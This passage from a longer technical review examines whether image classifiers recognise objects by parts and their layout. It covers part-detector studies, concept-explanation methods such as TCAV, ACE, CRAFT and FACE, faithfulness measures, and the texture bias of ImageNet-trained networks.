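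They treated each unit as a detector for each part. The receptive field at each peak in the unit's response served as a first guess at the part's location. Receptive fields are square and often much larger than the part, so they used regression to adjust the box's position and size. A guess counted as correct if the adjusted box and the true one had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.4, meaning they shared at least 40% of the area they covered together. They then used a search algorithm to choose the combination of units that detected the part best. The part counted as matched if the combination from the last convolutional layer had an average precision above 30 out of 100. Average precision is high when a detector finds most instances of a part and raises few false alarms.

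By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts had a match. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call this number modest, since they had made the test easy by showing the network only the area around each object, in images from the network's training set.

Even a count of 34 parts may be too high. With the same adjustment of the boxes, single units in the first layer, which respond to little more than edges and colours, scored 73.0 for the body of a bottle and 48.7 for the torso of a horse. When a part fills most of the object, a detector can locate it without recognising it. Two expert annotators looked at the ten images in each class that activated each unit most, and found units for only 24 of the 34 parts. The ten they did not confirm included four animal torsos and the bottle's body. But they also found units for many parts that had failed the stricter test, and for 29 parts missing from the original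 annotations.

For bicycles, the best single unit scored 57.1 on wheels. The best combinations scored only 9.9 on handlebars, 4.6 on saddles and 3.6 on chainwheels. The annotators did find units for the frame, hub and spokes. So there is good evidence that this network detected bicycle wheels, but much less evidence that it detected enough other parts to use the layout of a whole bicycle.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the matching for a much larger vocabulary. It marked the image regions where each unit's response was in that unit's top 0.5%, and compared these with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if their intersection over union (IoU) exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since if the unit's regions and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of 8% of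 each is enough.

Two studies found that only a small share of units detected parts. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had people describe the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Other raters accepted the descriptions of 194 units, of which 114 were for objects and only 16, about 6% of the layer, were for parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had found a similar share in their object detector, where an average of 7% of units responded to parts of a given class.

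Scene classifiers may have fewer part detectors because a whole object, such as a bed, is already a part of the scene. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found some support for this. Average precision over all parts was 23.2 in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and 18.1 in one trained on scenes.

With so many units and concepts, some matches could arise by chance. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the layer's responses, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them but keeps all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so chance alone does not explain the matches. The rotation also shows that a network can have the same information without a separate unit for each part, so the lack of a saddle unit does not prove that the network ignores saddles.

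### Whether the part detectors affect the decision

A unit can respond to wheels without having much effect on the score for "bicycle". Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each unit's output to zero in turn and measured how much the score for the correct class fell. On average, only 9 of the 256 units clearly affected the score for a given class. Around 18 units per class responded to parts, but only about four of them were among these 9. Most part detectors thus had little effect on their own, perhaps in some cases because other units responded to the same part and compensated.

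But 40% of the influential units were part detectors, compared with 7% of the others. Another 30% of the influential units responded to other recognisable things, mostly pieces of parts or groups of parts. Setting all the influential units for a class to zero lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while setting all the other units to zero lowered it by 28.8. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out parts in the photographs, and the wheel was the only annotated bicycle part whose removal made a clear difference.

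Overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a unit. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit from a scene classifier lowered accuracy over 365 classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but the loss was uneven across classes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues therefore measured how well a VGG-16 could tell one scene class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing them lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Over all classes, removing the 20 most important of the 512 units lowered average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

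This is strong evidence that a classifier can rely mostly on a few units with recognisable meanings to identify a class, but it doesn't show whether layout matters. Setting the snow unit to zero removes the evidence for snow everywhere in the image, so the score would fall whether the network needed snow below the trees or just snow somewhere.

### Part detectors in a bag of features

Part detectors alone do not show that a network uses layout, since the features in a bag-of-features model can be whole parts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues built a similar network to study the effect of wider layers. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position in the last feature maps. They then tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 units and added global average pooling and a linear classifier. The new network was only half a percentage point less accurate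 on scenes, and it had many more units that matched a concept. So recognisable detectors can develop in a network whose final step discards their positions. But the wider layer may have made up for some of the accuracy lost by discarding position, so the small drop does not show that the original AlexNet gained nothing from position.

The car unit in InceptionV1 is compatible with averaging too, because that network also averages its last feature maps over the image. The layout of wheels and windows affects the car unit before the averaging. The network could therefore add the evidence from two cars wherever each one is in the image, even though the parts of each car have to be in the right layout.

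The car unit is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks only use very small patches. A distant car may fit into one of BagNet's 33-pixel patches, but when a car fills the photograph, its wheels and windows are much more than 33 pixels apart. So a network can treat the whole image as a bag of features and still depend on the layout of parts within a single object. The patch view and the part view differ on how far apart two features can be before their arrangement stops mattering.

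### Agreement with human judgements of shape

If networks detect parts and their layout, they should be sensitive to shape even without texture. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested three ImageNet networks on drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named about 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15% for greyscale versions and a further 30% for silhouettes, but it stayed far above chance. People also found silhouettes the hardest, though they did better than the networks.

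A silhouette contains no fur or tyre tread, so the networks must have used the outline, though not necessarily all of it. A small patch of a bird's silhouette, for example, is enough to show the curve of its beak.

The same problem affects a second experiment, which used nine invented shapes. Each was tall, square or wide overall and had a spiky, smooth or blocky contour. People judged two spiky shapes to be similar even if one was tall and the other wide, and the upper layers of the networks grouped the shapes in much the same way. Kubilius and colleagues present this as agreement with perceived shape rather than physical form. But a small piece of contour can show whether a shape is spiky, whereas judging its height and width requires seeing the whole shape, so the networks could have agreed with people by using local shape.

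Kubilius and colleagues also used 22 sets of simple solid shapes to test the networks' sensitivity to properties that hardly change with viewpoint, such as whether edges are parallel. People notice changes in these properties more readily than equally large changes in, say, length. The networks showed the same preference, although they were less sensitive than people to whether a shape's main axis was straight or curved. Kubilius and colleagues say their results do not settle whether recognition depends on image features alone or on an explicit description of how parts relate to one another.

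### Networks trained on faces

Networks that recognise people provide more direct evidence of sensitivity to spacing. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) edited photographs of 48 women. In some images, they moved the eyes closer together or farther apart, or the mouth up or down. In others, they kept the spacing but replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's. They then compared pairs of opposite edits, such as the same face with its mouth moved up and with its mouth moved down.

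Two face-trained networks with very different designs each represented a face as a list of 512 numbers. The distance between two lists was one minus the cosine of the angle between them. In both networks, changing the spacing produced larger distances than changing the features, and pairs of faces that were far apart in one network were usually far apart in the other (a correlation of 0.92).

The edits to spacing had also changed more of the image than the replaced features had, so Strehle and colleagues calculated the same distances from the raw pixels. The distances in the networks were about the same as in the pixels for replaced features, but clearly larger for altered spacing. The networks had therefore amplified the differences in spacing, and the size of the edits cannot fully explain the result.

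Moving the mouth had the largest effect. A network could detect that change from a patch containing just the tip of the nose and the upper lip, so even this result does not show that the network relates features across the whole face. The result does rule out a network that detects eyes and mouths but discards all information about their spacing.

Findings about face networks may not hold for networks that classify objects such as bicycles. A face network has to tell apart thousands of people who all have two eyes above a nose and a mouth, and small differences in spacing help it do so. An ImageNet classifier has to give the same label to chairs of very different proportions, so sensitivity to spacing may do more harm than good. Strehle and colleagues use this contrast to explain why face networks respond to configuration while object classifiers have shown little sensitivity to global shape.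 They note that nearly all face networks start out as object classifiers and learn faces in a second round of training. If their explanation is right, sensitivity to spacing should increase during that second round, but they did not measure it before the networks had learned faces.

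## The view that explanations by parts describe the decision

InceptionV1 has a car unit that takes input from wheel detectors, and in AlexNet a few part detectors clearly affect the class scores. If networks generally work this way, a short list of parts with a number for each, such as "wheel, importance 0.6", could describe how a network reached its decision.

Unlike a heat map, such a list would identify what the network recognised. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". The method traced the mistake to two concepts, dirt and ski trousers, which are common in ImageNet's photographs of people with shovels. A user can then predict other mistakes, such as that the network may also label a photograph of a skier on muddy ground "shovel".

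### Learning a direction from examples

In 2017 Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". The user defines a concept by supplying pictures of it, and the method then works in five steps:

1. The user collects images that show the concept, such as wheels, and a set of random images. Thirty images per concept were enough in one of the tests.
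2. The network processes both sets, and the method records the responses $f(x)$ of one chosen layer to each image $x$.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the responses to wheels from the responses to random images. The direction at right angles to the boundary between them, $v$, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a bicycle, the method computes how the logit would change if the layer's response moved a tiny step in that direction. If $h$ is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the logit for "bicycle", this directional derivative is

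$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h(f(x)+\epsilon v)-h(f(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

5. The TCAV score is the share of the photographs $X$ of the class for which the derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X: S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

A TCAV score of 0.6 for "wheel" therefore means that a small step towards "wheel" would raise the logit for 60% of the bicycle photographs, not that wheels supply 60% of the evidence. Because the score uses only the sign of $S$, a concept with a tiny effect scores 1 if the effect is always positive. In the layer just before a linear classifier, $\nabla h$ is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

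Even two random sets of images produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated "dotted" as a concept for zebras, although the concept had scored highly.

Many of the results were expected, such as the importance of stripes for zebras and red for fire engines. Others were less obvious, such as the finding that, for dumbbells, arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. This agrees with earlier visualisations of what the network had learned for dumbbells, which included an arm holding the dumbbell.

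Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network that still classified the photographs correctly once the captions were removed must have learned to use the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, both the TCAV score for the picture and the accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions.

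When 50 people judged from heat maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can do better than heat maps. But it is easier to separate the effects of a caption and a picture than those of a wheel and a frame, because captions and pictures can vary independently, whereas most photographs of bicycle wheels also contain part of a frame.

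### Finding the concepts automatically

TCAV can test only the concepts that a user thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed this limit with a method named ACE. It divides 50 photographs of a class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size and records the responses of a late layer. It then clusters segments with similar responses and discards outliers. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and TCAV scores its importance.

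Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3 on 100 ImageNet classes. For police vans, the important concepts included the tyres and the police logo. For basketballs, the players' jerseys were more important than the ball. This makes sense, since 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected contained a jersey, but a user of TCAV might not have thought to test jerseys.

They also checked the importance scores by adding and removing concepts in 1,000 validation images. The five most important concepts alone restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

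In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. The network labelled more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras and ocean liners, and more than 40% correctly for over half of the classes. They connect this result with the success of BagNet. The result suggests that for some classes a list of concepts without their positions is nearly enough to explain the label. However, some of the segments may have been large enough to contain several parts in their normal arrangement. For the classes with low scores, the list must leave out information the network uses.

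CRAFT, the method that Fel and colleagues applied to the astronaut, changes both the pieces and the grouping. ACE surrounds its irregular segments with a uniform filling, which can itself affect the network. CRAFT uses rectangular crops instead, because modern networks already encounter crops during training. It collects the responses to all the crops in a table $A$, with one row per crop, and approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

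$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

This is non-negative matrix factorisation. Each column of $W$ is a concept, represented as a direction in the layer's space of responses, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Since no entry can be negative, the method describes a crop only by adding concepts, for example a lot of "wheel" plus a little "grass". Clustering would assign that crop to only one of the two concepts. If a concept looks like a mixture, the user can split it by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer.

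To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the responses and runs the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, a measure from the statistics of sensitivity analysis:

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

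Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if only concept $i$ could still vary. It includes the concept's interactions with other concepts. If the output were $M_{\text{wheel}}+M_{\text{frame}}$, each concept would have an importance of 0.5. If it were $M_{\text{wheel}}\times M_{\text{frame}}$, so that neither part counted without the other, each would have an importance of 4/7, or about 0.57. The wheel's importance is therefore similar in both cases, although it contributes independently of the frame only in the first.

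Fel and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. Participants studied images with the classifier's labels and explanations, then predicted its labels for new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who received no explanations.

| Task | CRAFT | Best heat-map method | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
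| Fossil leaves, which are hard for non-experts | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The result for huskies and wolves is the best evidence for explanations by concepts, because an explanation unrelated to the classifier's behaviour should not help anyone predict that behaviour. The advantage over heat maps was tiny on leaves. No method helped on foxes, and people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none. Explanations by concepts may therefore work best when a classifier relies on one conspicuous feature.

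### Building the parts into the network

The methods above explain a network after training. ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced, has the explanation built in. It learns a set of prototypes, which are representations of typical image parts, and compares the parts of a new image with them. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum

$$z_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the similarity between part of the image and prototype $j$, and $w_{cj}$ is the weight of that prototype for the class. "Wheel, 0.6" could then be a literal contribution to the score, the product of a similarity and a weight.

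The design reduces accuracy only slightly. On a dataset of 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3% of that of ordinary networks of the same kind. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 91.4%, close to the best results at the time.

Later designers objected to the fixed size of the patches. According to Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Patches*, small patches can be too small to interpret, and several of them may duplicate one concept when the relevant feature is large. Their network, PCMNet, learns which regions belong to a part. It scores the classes with

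$$o=W_1^{\top}z+W_2^{\top}g+b$$

where $z$ holds the similarities to the prototypes and $g$ describes everything outside the parts. Alehdaghi and colleagues added the second term so as not to lose features that are specific to one class. But this means that a list of prototypes with their weights no longer accounts for the whole score.

### Four assumptions

The meaning of "wheel, importance 0.6" differs between methods, but anyone who reads it as the reason for a classification makes four assumptions.

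| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail for a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | The score comes from the region shown | The "wheel" score also depends on the frame outside the highlighted region |
| Separability | A part's contribution can be stated without the other parts | The wheels count only if a frame is visible |
| Naming | The direction or prototype is the part people take it for | The "wheel" direction responds to spokes, or to whole bicycles |
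| Completeness | The listed concepts reproduce the output | Most of the score comes from features that are not on the list |

Researchers can test locality by changing pixels outside the region, and separability by removing parts individually and together. They need other tests for naming and completeness.

### Whether the name fits

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six image segments. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for human-labelled concepts, so the segments in each cluster look alike. In a second experiment, people described each concept in one word. On average, only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Another set of answers included "bike", "wheel" and "motorbike". People can thus agree that segments belong together without agreeing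 on whether they show a part or the whole object.

CRAFT's concepts were less obvious in a similar but probably harder test, in which the odd crop came from another concept of the same class. Machine-learning experts found the odd crop 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing.

Even complete agreement on a direction's name would only show how people see the examples. The direction could respond to something else that the examples share. Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a direction learned from pictures of chief executives, and the top three showed pinstripes. The "CEO" direction had apparently picked up the cloth of business suits. Sorting images this way can reveal biases in the examples, as Kim and colleagues point out. The result also shows why a consistent TCAV score can't confirm a name, since a direction that reliably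 stands for suits will pass the significance test even if it is named "CEO".

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested names more systematically. A concept bottleneck model scores an image on each of a list of named concepts, such as "yellow belly", and then predicts the class from these scores alone. The post-hoc version starts from a trained network, keeps its internal features fixed, learns a projection that turns them into concept scores, and trains a new final classifier on the scores. Learning the projection requires images with concept labels, which come either from a separate dataset or from labelling the task's own images with a model trained on images and text.

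Developers often judge such models by how accurately they predict the classes. To test how informative this measure is, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the learned projection with random numbers. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random "concepts". Models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random ones.

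A short derivation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the network's features $a$ have $d$ dimensions but really vary in only $m$ of them, so that $a=Uz$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and $m$ numbers $z$. A random matrix $P$ turns the features into $K$ scores, $c=Pa$. If $K$ is at least $m$, the final classifier can undo the projection:

$$a=U(PU)^{\dagger}c$$

The symbol $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which solves the equations for $z$. The classifier can then apply the original network's weights to $a$ and get the same predictions as before, whatever names a developer attaches to the scores. Real features satisfy the assumption only roughly, but the experiment shows that the effect occurs in practice.

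Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, using synthetic images of geometric objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained final classifier with a fixed rule that picks the correct class if every score matches its name. Guessing among the 36 classes would be right about 3% of the time.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
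|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, a model of images and text | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts | 85% | 100% | 4% |

A model might learn "striped" from abstract patterns and then misjudge which objects are striped, because the two sets of images look different. The final classifier could still learn which combinations of wrong scores go with each class. The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case, so its accuracy did not reveal that the scores had the wrong names.

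Random errors in the labels did little harm, whereas the errors of the labelling models did a lot. The reason lies in the average product of each label's error and the network's features,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\otimes f(x)\big]$$

where $\tilde c$ is the label supplied and $c^*$ the correct one. If the errors have nothing to do with the features, they cancel out and this product is zero. But if a model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the errors go together with water features, and the "boat" direction becomes partly a water direction.

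Schmalwasser and colleagues call such models unfaithful, meaning that their concept scores don't match the true concepts. Their study therefore tests whether the scores are named correctly. The final classifier does compute the class from the scores, so an explanation that lists them can be right about the computation but wrong about what the scores mean.

The worst figures may not apply to photographs of bicycles. The test images showed simple shapes on white backgrounds, and Schmalwasser and colleagues think Grounding DINO did badly because it was trained on natural images. Their warning signs also give conflicting results. The average correlation between label errors and features was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142 compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. This would make it the best choice of the three, but it did worst by far under the fixed rule.

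Some of the study's results also support concept explanations. When the concept labels were correct and the labelled images came from the task, the explanations named the right concepts. When the names were wrong, the mismatch between the labelled images and the task's images predicted the size of the errors, with a correlation above 0.9. A developer can estimate this mismatch without concept labels for the task by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart.

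### Whether the concepts reproduce the output

Researchers usually check a list of concepts by deleting the most important ones and measuring how much the class score falls. Fel and colleagues did this by setting concept amounts to zero. The score fell faster when they deleted concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) rejects this kind of test for two reasons. First, it is unclear how to delete a concept, since setting it to zero may leave traces of it or disturb other concepts. Second, deletion can produce responses that no real image would cause, and a network's behaviour in such cases is weak evidence of how it handles real images.

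They start instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should be enough to work out the network's output. Let $\phi(X)$ be the network's output for image $X$ and $E(X)$ the explanation. A surrogate $s$ is a rule that computes an output from the explanation alone, and $d$ measures the distance between the two outputs:

$$\text{Faith}(E;d,s)=\int d\big(\phi(X),\,s(E(X))\big)\,dX$$

A lower value means a more faithful explanation, and in practice an average over test images replaces the integral. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should be simple, because it represents the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should also use everything in the explanation, including the importance scores, and the distance should cover all classes.

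Their own measure, SURF, multiplies the amount $p_{ik}$ of each concept $k$ for class $i$ by its importance $\alpha_{ik}$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,p_{ik}$$

If an image has a "wheel" amount of 5 with importance 0.6 and a "frame" amount of 4 with importance 0.3, the predicted score for "bicycle" is 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2. SURF reports the average absolute error of these scores over all classes. It also turns the scores into probabilities and reports how much probability ends up on the wrong classes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

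Kumar and Ahuja compared SURF with two earlier measures on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs into 101 classes. They made a perfect explanation from the weights of the network's last layer, then randomised the importance scores, and finally randomised the concepts as well. A sensible measure should give a worse score at each step.

- The measure that came with ICE, a forerunner of CRAFT, still gave a perfect result when the importance scores were random. It rebuilds the network's features from the concepts and never uses the scores.
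- The measure that came with ConceptSHAP, which looks for concepts that preserve accuracy, trains a small neural network as its surrogate. In one version, the surrogate's top class matched the network's for only 9% of images with the perfect explanation, but for 98% with the fully random one.
- SURF's misplaced probability rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883.

The result for ConceptSHAP's measure shows especially clearly why a complicated surrogate is dangerous. Training the surrogate can make up for an explanation that contains no information about the network's concepts.

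Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to evaluate seven methods, with five concepts per class. None was faithful by this standard. The best, a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild features from a few active components), still misplaced 0.195 of the probability. CRAFT misplaced 0.878, almost as much as the random explanation, although its surrogate picked the same top class as the network for 90.6% of images. Giving CRAFT more concepts improved its result little or not at all.

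How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variance, and Fel and colleagues did not design them as weights that turn concept amounts into logits. If the class scores computed from them are too small, softmax spreads the probability across all the classes even when the right class scores highest. With 101 classes, for example, a class that scores 1 while the rest score 0 gets a probability below 3%. Scaling up all the class scores by the same factor might therefore remove much of CRAFT's error in the probabilities. Some disagreement would remain, because scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, and the surrogate's order had a correlation of only 0.068 with the network's.

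A defender could also object to the requirement that an explanation cover every class. CRAFT looks for bicycle concepts in photographs that the network labels "bicycle", but SURF also uses those concepts to predict the bicycle score of a photograph of a cat. Kumar and Ahuja themselves name this mismatch as one cause of the large errors. The requirement is probably too strict for someone who only wants to know what bicycle photographs have in common, but it is reasonable for someone asking why the network chose "bicycle" over "motorbike", since the answer depends on both scores for the same photograph.

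SURF works only on a network's final layer, where the logits are a linear function of the features, so its scope is narrower than its definition of faithfulness suggests. Kumar and Ahuja also say developers should combine it with a test of whether people understand the explanation.

### Fitting the concepts to the predictions

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tried to make concepts more complete by changing how the method finds them. They observe that CRAFT and ICE are designed to find concepts that rebuild the network's features as closely as possible, regardless of how the final classifier uses those features, so a small error in an important direction can change the prediction. When they rebuilt the features of correctly classified train photographs from CRAFT's concepts, the classifier recognised only 40% of the photographs.

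FACE therefore adds a second term to the factorisation:

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(UW^{\top})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the final classifier followed by softmax. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the probabilities from the rebuilt features differ from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. A small divergence guarantees that the probabilities are close, by Pinsker's inequality.

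The change can alter the explanation. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the body fur first. For people with grey hair, CRAFT identified the hair and FACE identified facial features. Bhusal and colleagues argue that the less intuitive explanations are more faithful, since a network need not use the features that people would.

The comparison of the methods used 10,000 correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class. The deletion score is higher when accuracy falls faster as the most important concepts are removed.

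| Method | KL divergence, ResNet-34 | KL divergence, MobileNetV2 | Deletion score, ResNet-34 | Deletion score, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.359 | 0.469 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| FACE | 0.220 | 0.221 | 0.891 | 0.882 |

FACE clearly preserved the predictions of MobileNetV2 better, but on ResNet-34 the improvement over CRAFT was slight. By Pinsker's inequality, FACE's average divergence of 0.220 allows up to 0.33 of the probability to be on the wrong classes, and CRAFT's 0.240 allows up to 0.35. FACE also preserved predictions best on two other datasets, one of everyday scenes and one of faces.

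The large gains in the deletion score are harder to interpret if Kumar and Ahuja are right about deletion tests. Their benchmark did not include FACE, so how FACE would do on SURF is unknown. FACE's KL term has a weakness similar to that of the measure that came with ICE, because it is computed by passing the rebuilt features through the original classifier, without using the importance scores that a user would read.

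Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts, and that the method does not transfer easily from convolutional networks to vision transformers. The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning for each dataset, and they used $10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and $10^{5}$ for the faces.

Matching a network's predictions also doesn't show which parts the network used. If rabbits' heads and fur nearly always appear together, a factorisation that emphasises heads could preserve the predictions as well as one that emphasises fur.

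## Whether the local evidence is texture or the shape of small parts

CRAFT and FACE produced conflicting explanations of how a network recognises rabbits, one based on the fur, which is a texture, and the other on the head, which is a part with its own shape. The same question of texture or shape arises for the patch view, because a patch that counts as evidence for a bicycle could show tyre tread or the curve of a rim. Only the rim would come close to justifying an explanation that names the wheel.

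### Images with the shape of one class and the texture of another

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by shape, as most researchers then assumed, or by texture. When the texture was removed from photographs, leaving silhouettes or edge drawings, the networks recognised the objects much less often than people did. This could have been because the networks relied on texture, or because networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on any image that looks unlike a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, which keep both cues but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

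The starting images were 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as bicycle, bottle and elephant, and 48 texture images, three for each category. The animal textures typically showed skin or fur, and those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. The test included only photographs and textures that all four networks classified correctly, so a network could not favour one cue because it had failed to recognise the other in its original image.

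A style transfer algorithm then combined an object photograph $x_o$ with a texture image $x_t$. In outline, it searches for an image $x$ that minimises

$$\alpha\,\lVert F(x)-F(x_o)\rVert^2+\beta\sum_l\lVert G^l(x)-G^l(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $F$ stands for a network's feature responses at each position, and $G^l$ is the Gram matrix of layer $l$, the same table of co-occurring features that Brendel and Bethge used to texturise photographs. The first term keeps the object's contours in place, and the second covers the image with the new texture. The 1,280 images made this way include a cat with the skin of an elephant.

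Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues translated the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. If $n_s$ is the number of images classified by shape and $n_t$ the number classified by texture, then

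$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Images that received any other label do not count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat. Olah and colleagues found the car unit in GoogLeNet, so a network can contain detectors sensitive to layout and still classify by texture in most conflicts between shape and texture.

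The shape bias does not distinguish global shape from local shape. A network could recognize the cat from its outline or from the contour of one ear. The shape bias also does not test sensitivity to configuration, which Doshi and colleagues designed their Configural Shape Score to measure.

### Training on images with unreliable textures

To test whether networks prefer texture because ImageNet requires little else, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicts the class. They redrew every photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. They chose a different, faster style transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by getting used to the traces of one algorithm.

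ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet. Since the architecture was the same, the texture bias must come largely from the training data. The retrained network was also more robust to most distortions, including noise and changes in contrast, but more sensitive to blur.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on the new images to find out whether local features were still enough. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

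| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" concludes that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to integrate information over long distances. The accuracy gap between ResNet-50 and the BagNets supports this, because it is wider on Stylized-ImageNet than on ImageNet. But BagNet-33 still had the right class among its top five answers for almost half of the images, even though it used only small patches with the texture of an unrelated painting. Some local evidence other than texture must have survived, probably short pieces of contour. A network trained on these images could therefore increase its shape bias partly by learning local shape, without learning the outline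 of the whole object.

### Which part of training causes the bias

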